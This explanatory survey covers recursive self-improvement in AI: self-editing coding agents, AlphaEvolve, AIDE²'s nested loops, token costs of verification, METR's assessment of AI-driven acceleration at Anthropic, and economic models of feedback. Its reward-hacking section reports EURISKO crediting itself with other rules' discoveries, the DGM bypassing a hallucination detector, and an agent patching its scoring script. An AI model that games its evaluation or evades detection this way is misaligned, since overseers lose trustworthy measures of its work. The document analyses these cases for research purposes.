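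On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks in existing Python projects, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model's weights never changed, so the gains came from the scaffold. The scaffold's new features included finer editing tools, better handling of long inputs, and a procedure that generates several solutions and has the model review them.

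Zhang and colleagues also tested versions with parts of the method removed. In one, the original agent made every edit, so improvements never reached the editor. This version scored 39.0% on SWE-bench, according to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷. About 19 of the 30 points therefore did not need a self-improving editor, and the other 11 are the evidence that better coding agents are also better at editing themselves. The other version, which had no archive and built each agent on the latest one, also did worse than the full DGM.

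The 11-point difference is encouraging, but one lucky early edit can benefit every later agent in the same search, so several runs of each version would be needed to show that the difference is reliable. The evidence that the features are useful is stronger, because Zhang and colleagues report that the features also helped with other models, benchmarks and tasks. An improvement that only exploited the quirks of one model or benchmark would not have helped with others.

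People still chose the DGM's model and benchmarks. They also wrote the rules for the archive and for choosing parents, and the DGM could not edit those rules. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes as the DGM's successor, scores a potential parent by how well its descendants perform, since the agent that codes best may not produce the best descendants.

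### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) improves programs that people give it. One was part of the software for training Gemini, the model AlphaEvolve itself uses to write code. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 reports that AlphaEvolve made an important matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

These two figures show how little was left to gain from that routine. If it ran 1.23 times as fast, its running time fell by about 19%. For this to save 1% of the total, the routine must have taken up about

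$$\frac{1\%}{0.19} \approx 5\%$$

of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%, so larger savings have to come from many different routines. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and compiler-generated code among AlphaEvolve's other targets.

Saving 1% of a large training run is worth a lot of money, but it doesn't make AlphaEvolve better at finding more savings. This is self-iteration without recursion, unless the money or time saved goes into a model that is better at finding them.

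AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. A language model modifies some of the better ones, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best correct programs go back into the population. The user usually supplies the evaluator, the problem description and the starting program, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains. Writing these can be most of the work. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, experts spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

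Later uses have kept this division of labour. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to programs that compute on encrypted data using Google's AI chips, and a human programmer again supplies the instructions, starting code and evaluator. The method also works outside Google, where the open-source system in *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. But only Google can measure how much time AlphaEvolve saved in training Gemini.

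### AIDE² and its eight-day run

In July 2026, the start-up Weco AI announced that its system AIDE² had spent eight days rewriting a research agent without human help, and had overtaken a version that engineers had worked on for two years. The full account, *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), appeared in September and described two nested loops.

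In the inner loop, a research agent improves programs for tasks such as training a model or solving a competitive programming puzzle. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code. Each new version of the research agent submits one program per task, and its grade is the programs' average private score, measured on data the research agent can't access. The research agent has access only to a separate public score while it works. The outer loop keeps a rewrite if its grade is the highest so far. Every version gets the same budget for each task, so a larger budget can't explain a higher grade.

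The outer agent made 99 proposals and the loop kept seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's human-engineered agent scored 0.749. Two further runs kept two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the final agent on four benchmarks that had played no part in the selection (± gives one standard error):

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Final agent | Human-engineered agent |
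|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0 ± 0.9 | 19.9 ± 1.1 | 19.6 ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent clearly improved on the starting one. Its lead over the human-engineered agent is convincing only on ALE-Bench, where the human-engineered agent did no better than the starting one. On MLE-Bench and FML-Bench, the lead is small enough to be due to chance. The weather result comes from three runs of one task, but it is striking because the final agent found nearly the same solution every time, while the human-engineered agent came close at most once.

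Two changes probably explain much of the gain. The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring program, so it often spent the whole run refining one idea. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as a cautious edit or an aggressive rewrite, and every five steps it tries a different strategy on the best program so far. It also reads a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history. By the end of a run, this made its prompts about 50 times shorter on two of the benchmarks.

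The improved scaffold helped other models too. On ALE-Bench, with $20 per run, the inexpensive Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 with the improved scaffold, while Anthropic's much more expensive Fable 5 scored 1796 with the starting one. On MLE-Bench, though, the improved scaffold made no measurable difference to Fable 5's performance.

In the eight-day run, the human-engineered agent, running on Claude Opus 4.7, did all the rewriting, and each accepted version was only the code that it edited next. Huxiu's statement that each accepted version took over as the researcher in the next round is wrong for this run. The comparison between eight days and two years is misleading, because the agent doing the rewriting was the product of those two years.

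Srikanth and colleagues tested whether an improved agent was a better improver, in what they call the ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps, and compared these with three runs under the human-engineered agent. The average final grades were 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. Runs under the improved agent reached their final level after about 20 steps instead of 40, but Srikanth and colleagues call the results inconclusive because there were only three runs of each, and say that more would cost too much. Using the original starting agent in the outer loop as the comparison would have tested more directly whether the rewriting made that agent a better improver.

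According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, Weco defines four levels and publicly claims to have reached only Level 1, at which self-improvement becomes more cost-effective than human research. Level 2 requires the improved agent to be better at making improvements, and Level 3 requires progress to keep accelerating on the same budget. Nobody outside Weco has fully replicated the Level 1 result yet.

### Why the best of many variants looks too good

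Any loop that tests many variants and keeps the best will tend to keep lucky ones. Suppose 100 variants are equally good, and each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest of 100 such errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero, so the winner will look about

$$2.5 \times 3 = 7.5 \text{ points}$$

better than it is. With 10 variants the figure is 4.6 points, and with 1,000 it is 9.7. Searching harder makes the illusion larger.

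Chance can also produce a series of apparent improvements. If all variants are equally good, the *k*-th one tested has a chance of 1/*k* of being the best so far. The expected number of new records after the first variant is then

$$\sum_{k=2}^{100} \frac{1}{k} \approx 4.2.$$

So AIDE²'s seven accepted rewrites are only weak evidence of steady progress, and the two and four accepted in the other runs are no more than chance would produce. The size of the gain is better evidence. If the random error in the grade were 0.01, for example, the best of 100 equally good agents would appear to gain about 0.025, while AIDE² gained 0.075. The held-out benchmarks are stronger evidence still, because luck in selecting an agent does not carry over to new tests.

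A lucky score can also block progress. Suppose the current best variant's recorded score is 3 points too high, and the next variant is truly 2 points better. If the new variant's score has a standard error of 3 points, it has only a 37% chance of beating the recorded score, compared with 75% if that score had been accurate. The remedy is to retest the leading variants on fresh tasks before accepting any of them.

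Running more tests per variant also helps, but the number of attempts rises quickly. For an agent that solves about half its tasks, measuring the success rate with a standard error of 3 percentage points takes roughly 280 tasks. Testing 100 variants this thoroughly takes 28,000 attempts, and halving the error would take four times as many.

### Reward hacking and hidden tests

Repeating a test reduces random error, but it doesn't help if the test rewards the wrong thing. A selection loop can produce reward hacking even if no agent is trying to cheat, because some of the many variants it generates happen to exploit a gap between the score and the real goal, and the loop keeps those.

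Self-modifying programs have long been prone to raising their scores without improving at the task. Zhao Zhimin's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) describes an early case in EURISKO, a 1981 program by Douglas Lenat that could rewrite its own problem-solving rules. Each rule had a rating that rose when it contributed to a discovery, and one rule got close to the top rating by adding its name to the credits for other rules' discoveries. According to 卡皮巴拉在硅谷, the DGM more recently did something similar when the goal was to reduce hallucinations, sometimes bypassing the mechanism for detecting them.

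Hidden tests help because a variant can't get accepted through a trick that raises only the visible score. In the AIDE² runs, about a quarter of the rejected variants that received a grade had beaten the current best on the visible score, so a loop that relied on that score might have kept them. But the loop also uses the hidden score once for every variant, and can gradually adapt to it. Measuring the result therefore requires a third set of tests that never influences selection.

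Srikanth and colleagues also checked for reward hacking on a kind of task not used in the selection. Agents had to speed up small routines for graphics chips, and the researchers then put the routines into real training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if the routine crashed there or lost more than half of its measured speed-up. The rate was 55% for the starting agent, 32% for the final agent and 39% for the human-engineered one. The gap between the final and human-engineered agents is about three cases out of 38 and could easily be chance. The drop from 55% to 32% is more likely to be real, but 32% is still high.

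Hidden tests don't reveal flaws that the visible and hidden scores share, and they work only if agents can't alter the scoring. In AIDE², one scoring script failed every test case if any one crashed, and the final agent altered the scoring with a patch that prevented this. The repair was sensible, but part of the rise in the grade may have come from fairer scoring rather than a better agent. A less benign patch could also have raised the grade.

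### The cost of verification

Testing is also expensive, and *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes ELITE, a system designed to avoid most of it. An agent proposes several improvements to its own code and implements each one separately. The language model then reads all the versions, identifies which changes complement or contradict one another, and combines a compatible set into one new agent. Simple automatic checks confirm that the new agent runs, but benchmark scores are not used to choose the changes.

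On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark, ELITE improved its agent from 60.0% to 85.6%. The DGM reached 86.7% but took 8.8 times as long as ELITE, and the HGM reached 88.3% but took 3.2 times as long. With so few tasks, the three final scores are statistically indistinguishable. When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, performance fell sharply.

ELITE's success suggests that much of what these loops discover is already familiar to the model. The model's training data presumably included many coding agents, and it can recognise a sensible editing tool without testing it. If so, ELITE should do well when the starting agent lacks standard features, and struggle once progress depends on ideas whose value nobody can judge by reading the code.

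Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured what self-improvement costs in tokens, counting both the work on the tasks and the work on the agent. They gave six methods two streams of tasks, one of 105 programming tasks and one of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, using two different models. One method was deliberately simple. After every four tasks, the model looked at its failures and rewrote a single note of at most 2,048 tokens, with no testing at all. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the terminal tasks, four of the self-improving methods compared as follows with an agent that never changed:

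| Method | Tasks solved | Total tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| No self-improvement | 69.7% | 186 |
| One short note | 78.7% | 215 |
| Meta-Harness (rewrites the scaffold's code) | 77.5% | 763 |
| RRSI (rewrites the scaffold's code) | 74.2% | 606 |
| EvoSkill (builds a library of skills) | 71.9% | 899 |

Across all four combinations of model and task stream, the note did at least as well as the three token-intensive methods and used 66% to 71% fewer tokens on average. Verification accounted for 75% to 94% of the tokens those three used to improve themselves. EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest versions it had already saved, more than twice as many as it used on the tasks themselves.

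The difference in cost is much clearer than the difference in accuracy. The note's lead over Meta-Harness in the table is a single task, and Zhang, Li and Wang tried only one order of the terminal tasks. The setup also disadvantaged methods that depend on testing by giving them only two or four earlier tasks on which to compare versions. A success rate measured on four tasks can easily be off by 25 points, so these costly tests provided very little information. RRSI was designed to prevent overfitting, and Huxiu reports that RRSI's developers found gains of up to 4.3 points on unfamiliar benchmarks, but they had optimised it in a different setting.

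Expensive improvements may also need more time to pay off. In the table's setting, Meta-Harness used about 0.34 million fewer tokens per task than the agent with the note, after spending 578 million on improving itself. If it stopped there and the saving held, it would break even after

$$\frac{578}{0.34} \approx 1{,}700 \text{ tasks}.$$

That is worthwhile for a company that runs the same agent on thousands of similar tasks a day, but the note is the better choice for someone with 89 tasks.

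## Is AI already speeding up the development of AI?

AI is probably already speeding up AI development at one company, Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company was by then likely improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, thinks the use of AI in research and development caused most of the speed-up. Both judgements are uncertain, and outsiders can't check most of the evidence because Anthropic removed it from the public version of the report.

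### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal records. According to thezvi, a newsletter that quotes the assessment at length, the material they received included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, measures of how efficient the algorithms had become, headcount, lines of code, spending on AI agents and staff surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR had no access to the unreleased models and did not ask to try them.

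Anthropic's own document on its Haiku 5.5 model put the speed-up at 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure by adding the scores of newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4 in the assessment, finished training between July and October. METR placed the unreleased models on its timeline by the day most employees could use them.

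METR relies on donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, although they give it free use of their models, as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes. Its team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so METR was not confirming something it already believed. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

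### How the index measures pace

No single benchmark can track several years of progress, because models soon get nearly everything on it right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR used Anthropic's version of it, the AECI. An index of this kind assumes that a model *m* with ability $C_m$ will achieve, on a benchmark *b* with difficulty $D_b$, a score of about

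$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. Researchers fit all the abilities and difficulties at once. Two models that never took the same test can then still get comparable numbers, as long as other models took both tests.

Suppose $\alpha_b$ is 1. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and models one, two, and three units better score 73%, 88%, and 95%. The index treats these as equal steps, although the score rises by 23 points, then 15, then 7. That is reasonable, since the last few problems are often the hardest, but ability has no natural unit to check the scale against. A scale that stretched the upper end would make recent progress look faster.

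METR found that the AECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a simpler version of this finding, that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. When METR changed its assumption about the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, there would be almost no speedup to explain. METR's overall judgement of "about twice" also rests on the internal evidence, and its staff wrote that 1.3 or 3 would not surprise them. Some staff disagreed with the majority even on that.

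The index also mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so METR limits its claim to "well-specified tasks". Progress on vaguer work, such as deciding what to research, may be slower. But according to METR, the AECI could also understate progress, because it has at times grown more slowly than the models' effects outside the laboratory.

### A jump, a late start or a lasting change

One year of fast progress could reflect a one-time jump rather than a lasting increase in pace. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways and put the recent slope at 29 index points a year. Dividing by 1.9, the ratio of the new slope to the old, gives an old slope of about 15. A 29-point increase in one year could be steady progress at the new rate, or 15 points of ordinary progress plus a single jump of 14. The forecast for the following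 year would be 29 points in the first case and 15 in the second.

Claude Mythos is an obvious candidate for a jump, since it belongs to a larger class of model than Anthropic's earlier ones. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits the data well. Scores kept rising quickly with the newer unreleased models, which is evidence against a jump alone. On this reading, progress has accelerated, but by less than METR's main figure.

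A more damaging objection is that coding agents may not have caused the speedup. In a comment added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) in November 2026, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ordinary Epoch index also roughly doubled in pace in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused that change. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024 and a very similar one in late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, so Anthropic may have benefited from reasoning training a year later than OpenAI did.

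Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports the first half of this argument. Epoch fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted results left out of the fit. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models.

METR concedes that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. But it claims that AI's contribution has grown since late 2025 and now accounts for most of the difference.

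These explanations make different predictions about OpenAI. If agents are now the main cause at Anthropic, OpenAI should speed up a second time, since its researchers also use agents heavily. There is no reason to expect this if the cause is the late arrival of reasoning training. OpenAI's scores show no second speedup so far, but this is only weak evidence for nostalgebraist's view because OpenAI's heavy use of agents is very recent. In June 2026, its agents still did less work, measured in hours, than its people.

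### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR, which had figures on compute for many kinds of training, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the steeper slope. Anthropic trains each generation of models with more compute than the last, but it did so before October 2025 too, so the old trend already includes that effect, and compute could explain a steeper slope only if it had started growing faster.

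That leaves better research, which could come from AI, from more or better staff, or from a few good ideas. One employee told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, according to Brinsa, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. METR's own guess is about 80%, and it stresses how uncertain that number is. Taken literally, an acceleration from 1 to 1.9 with 80% of the increase due to AI means that AI alone would have raised the pace to

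$$1 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 1.72$$

times the old rate. If AI's share were only half, the figure would be 1.45.

Even these numbers imply a large effect on research. Suppose that half of the old progress came from growing compute, which continues as before, and half from research. For the total to reach 1.9, the research half must run at a rate *x* such that

$$0.5 + 0.5x = 1.9,$$

which gives *x* = 2.8. METR makes a similar point in words. It says that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because progress depends on compute and because research tends to bring diminishing returns, so other inputs would have to grow remarkably fast.

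Employees described AI mainly as an assistant. One researcher said that some experiments had not seemed worth a day or two of programming, and that the team now tries far more ideas. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, summarising METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. But METR saw signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role, which matters for whether the speed-up can sustain itself.

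### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public. Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR could say only that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its own conclusions depended on that material, which they did.

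Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish gave the same reason and a commercial one. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that details of what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster, adding to the risks that METR worries about.

The safety argument is plausible because competitors would want a list of methods that work. It is a better reason to hide the methods than to hide how much they helped, but a number can also reveal a method, for example by showing which part of training improved most. METR says some redactions are hard even to describe without revealing what they cover. Anthropic was also about to go public, so it had ordinary business reasons to control what rivals and investors learned.

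Brinsa objects to the timing as well as the secrecy. Models that help build their successors may be in use for months before outsiders hear of them, and if the interval between generations shrinks, outside reviewers will fall further behind. thezvi thinks Congress should see the full report and supports a suggestion that it subpoena Anthropic.

Publishing all the evidence would not settle the matter. METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. METR's graph includes scores for the unreleased models, but outsiders can verify only the public models' scores. nostalgebraist sees a break in Anthropic's trend in the public scores alone. thezvi says one could also read them as a jump at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged. The public scores therefore support the claim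 that Anthropic's progress changed in some way, but they are much weaker evidence that the faster pace will last.

### Anthropic's lower estimates and its threshold of two

Until November, Anthropic's statements were more cautious. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. In September, the company still reported no sustained twofold acceleration.

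| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's document on Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's analysis of the AECI, November | 1.9 |
| METR's overall judgement, November | about 2 |
| dprkay's alternative fit | 1.63, after a one-off jump |

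METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is wide enough that most of these numbers are statistically indistinguishable. The difference between 1.9 and 2 gets attention because Anthropic uses a factor of two as a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, to meet this threshold, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI automating that research rather than to compute or other inputs.

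Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. She believes Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. In the filing for its share sale, the company says it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

The answer depends on the baseline. METR compares the present with March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress before AI contributed meaningfully to it. If progress in some earlier period was 20% faster than in METR's baseline period, a speedup factor of 1.9 would fall to 1.9 / 1.2 ≈ 1.6. The index also covers only a narrow range of tasks, whereas the policy refers to overall capabilities.

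METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to the August report, agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. It also finds that the public report understated the acceleration. On the day METR published the review, McCandlish promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands against its policy.

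### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what the increase means for research.

One standard model from economics treats a researcher's output *R* as a combination of code *C* and all other work *N*, such as choosing ideas and interpreting results:

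$$R = C^{c} N^{1-c}.$$

Here *c* is the share of working time spent on code. If that share is half, and the amount of code rises eightfold while other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of $8^{0.5} \approx 2.8$. If the share is a quarter, the factor is $8^{0.25} \approx 1.7$. Kwa compared several models, using his own assumptions, and the gain from coding agents was more than twofold in all of them. He notes that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

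His calculation assumes that a line of code today is as useful as a line from before 2025. But AI systems often write longer code than people do, and when code is easy to produce, people are more likely to build things they would not otherwise have bothered with. If only half of the new code were as useful as the old, the eightfold increase would shrink to fourfold, and the factor of 2.8 would fall to 2.

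The formula also assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. If every finding instead needed a fixed amount of each, and coding took half the time, even instant code could only double a researcher's output, because the other work would still take as long as before. One of Kwa's readers observed that the amount of useful code could then only double as well. An eightfold rise in code would mean either that the model is wrong or that most of the extra code adds nothing.

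Further delays separate one researcher's output from the progress of a whole company. An experiment that takes an afternoon to program may still have to wait for chips, and ten quick experiments may all fail. This helps make sense of the most extreme number in METR's assessment. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji on how much the company's best internal model increased their productivity. Their average answer in October was about 12 times, double the figure from a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5.

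Productivity could rise twelvefold while research moves only about twice as fast. For example, if research output depended on labour with an exponent of 0.3 and on computing power with an exponent of 0.7, then 12 times the labour with the same computing power would give $12^{0.3} \approx 2.1$ times the output. But METR treats the polls behind the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought.

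In its May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on staff survey answers. It objected to the survey's size and to the wording and framing of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how badly people make such judgements. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about today's models, but it is still a good reason not to accept people's impressions of their own speed.

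### What share of the work does AI do?

Another measure is how much of the research AI carries out. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led it, and those models might misjudge what counts as leading in the same ways Claude does.

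A share of the work is not a measure of speed. Suppose that the 26% refers to the time people would have needed, that Claude does its part instantly, and that nothing else changes. The remaining 74% then sets the pace, and research runs

$$\frac{1}{0.74} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. To get from there to METR's figures, AI must also speed up the three quarters of the work that people lead. This agrees with what employees told METR, that most of the benefit comes from assistance rather than from work AI does alone.

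OpenAI has published figures of a similar kind. On 6 September 2026, it announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) summarises the data behind the claim. OpenAI's research organisation logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work. By mid-August, the median researcher who used coding agents used more than $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's customer prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000.

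These figures measure effort, so an agent that spends a day on a dead end still adds a full workday to the total, along with a large bill. A person had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. The number of experiments per researcher, which is closer to a measure of results, also reached a record in August. But OpenAI says this coincided with wider use of its agents and more available computing power, so the increase can't be attributed to the agents alone.

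Agents rarely did high-level planning at OpenAI. The company wrote, in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that the performance of OpenAI's models on tasks from its real research has been flat, even as their benchmark scores rose. If he is right, the capability indices may overstate how much more useful the models have become to the people building them.

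### Agents as researchers

A more direct test is to give an agent a whole research question and have experts judge the result. Kirgis and colleagues did this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), with agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were still unpublished, so the agents could not have found the answers in their training data or online.

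The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected the agents' research in both cases. A repeat on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and authors may be hard to please when someone else answers their question differently. Still, the pattern fits the other evidence. AI has become very good at programming experiments, which is a well-specified task. Deciding which experiment would convince a sceptical colleague is much harder to specify or score, and a laboratory can double its pace on the AECI without its models improving much at such decisions. It would be good to repeat Kirgis and colleagues' test on the models Anthropic's staff now have, which are considerably stronger than Opus 4.8, but so far only Anthropic could do so.

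## When would self-improvement feed on itself?

Self-improvement would feed on itself if each gain in AI software sped up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next gain. A rough estimate from September 2026 put the feedback at a little over half the required strength. Anthropic's faster pace is consistent with that estimate, because feedback well below the threshold can double the pace of progress without causing it to keep accelerating.

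### Good's argument as a formula

Good did not say how long each redesign would take. To work it out, let *A* be the level of AI software, on a scale where doubling *A* halves the computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. A standard model of research, from the economist Charles Jones, gives the growth rate of *A* as

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = k\,R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}.$$

Here $\dot{A}$ is the speed at which *A* rises, *R* is research effort and *k* is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort raises the growth rate. If λ is 0.5, four times the effort doubles the growth rate. λ is probably below 1, because extra researchers often duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If β is 0.5, the same effort produces half the growth rate once software is four times as good.

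When people do the research, *R* rises only as fast as companies hire. Good's machine does the research itself, so *R* rises with *A*. In the simplest version, software that is twice as good does twice as much research, and the growth rate becomes

$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} \propto A^{\lambda-\beta}.$$

If λ − β is 0.2, each doubling of *A* makes growth $2^{0.2} \approx 1.15$ times as fast, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long. If λ − β is −0.2, the next doubling takes 1.15 times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes a year:

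| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth doubling | 7 months | 21 months |
| Tenth doubling | 3 months | 42 months |
| All ten doublings | 5.8 years | 20.2 years |

In the first case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 7.7 years. Real software can't become infinitely good, so the formula must fail before then. Either the exponents change or research effort stops keeping up with *A*. For example, a routine that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. But ten doublings make software about a thousand times better, so growth could be dramatic for several years before the formula failed. In the second case, software still improves a thousandfold in twenty years without any extra people or chips.

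λ and β are hard to measure separately, but their ratio is easier to measure. When software and research effort both grow steadily, λ/β equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses estimates in which software and effort each roughly triple every year. That makes the ratio about 1, which is the border between the two cases.

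### Why a bottleneck weakens the feedback

Research effort may not keep up with software, because AI may speed up only part of the work. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the overall effect. If a share *p* of the work goes *s* times as fast, the whole job goes

$$\frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

times as fast. Speeding up 80% of the work tenfold gives 1 / (0.2 + 0.08), or about 3.6. Speeding up the same 80% a hundredfold gives 4.8, and no improvement to that part can give more than 5. The first tenfold improvement in AI thus makes research 3.6 times as fast, while the second adds only about a third to that.

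The same arithmetic applies to the software. If training a model involves two processes and AI reduces the resources needed for only one, the other soon accounts for nearly all of the total. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the process AI hasn't improved dominates. They suggest that AI may help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in running a finished model more efficiently, and less with new network designs, which take many resources to test.

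A spurt can restart if AI learns to do the neglected part too. Good's ultraintelligent machine could, by definition, do all the intellectual work, so humans would no longer be a bottleneck, but it would still have to wait for its experiments to run.

### Are experiments the bottleneck?

AI companies use most of their research computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and 10% for the final training of its products. If AI systems multiply how much thinking a company can do but the number of chips stays the same, the effect depends on how well more thinking can replace more experiments.

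Economists describe this with an elasticity of substitution, σ. Let *L* be the amount of thinking, by people and AI together, and *E* the computing power for experiments. If both matter equally at the start, research effort is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{r} + \tfrac{1}{2}E^{r}\right)^{1/r}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-r}.$$

At σ = 1, where *r* is zero, the formula turns into $R = \sqrt{LE}$. A hundred times as much thinking with the same computing power then has very different effects:

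| σ | Research effort | Upper limit, however much thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | none |
| 2 | 30 times | none |

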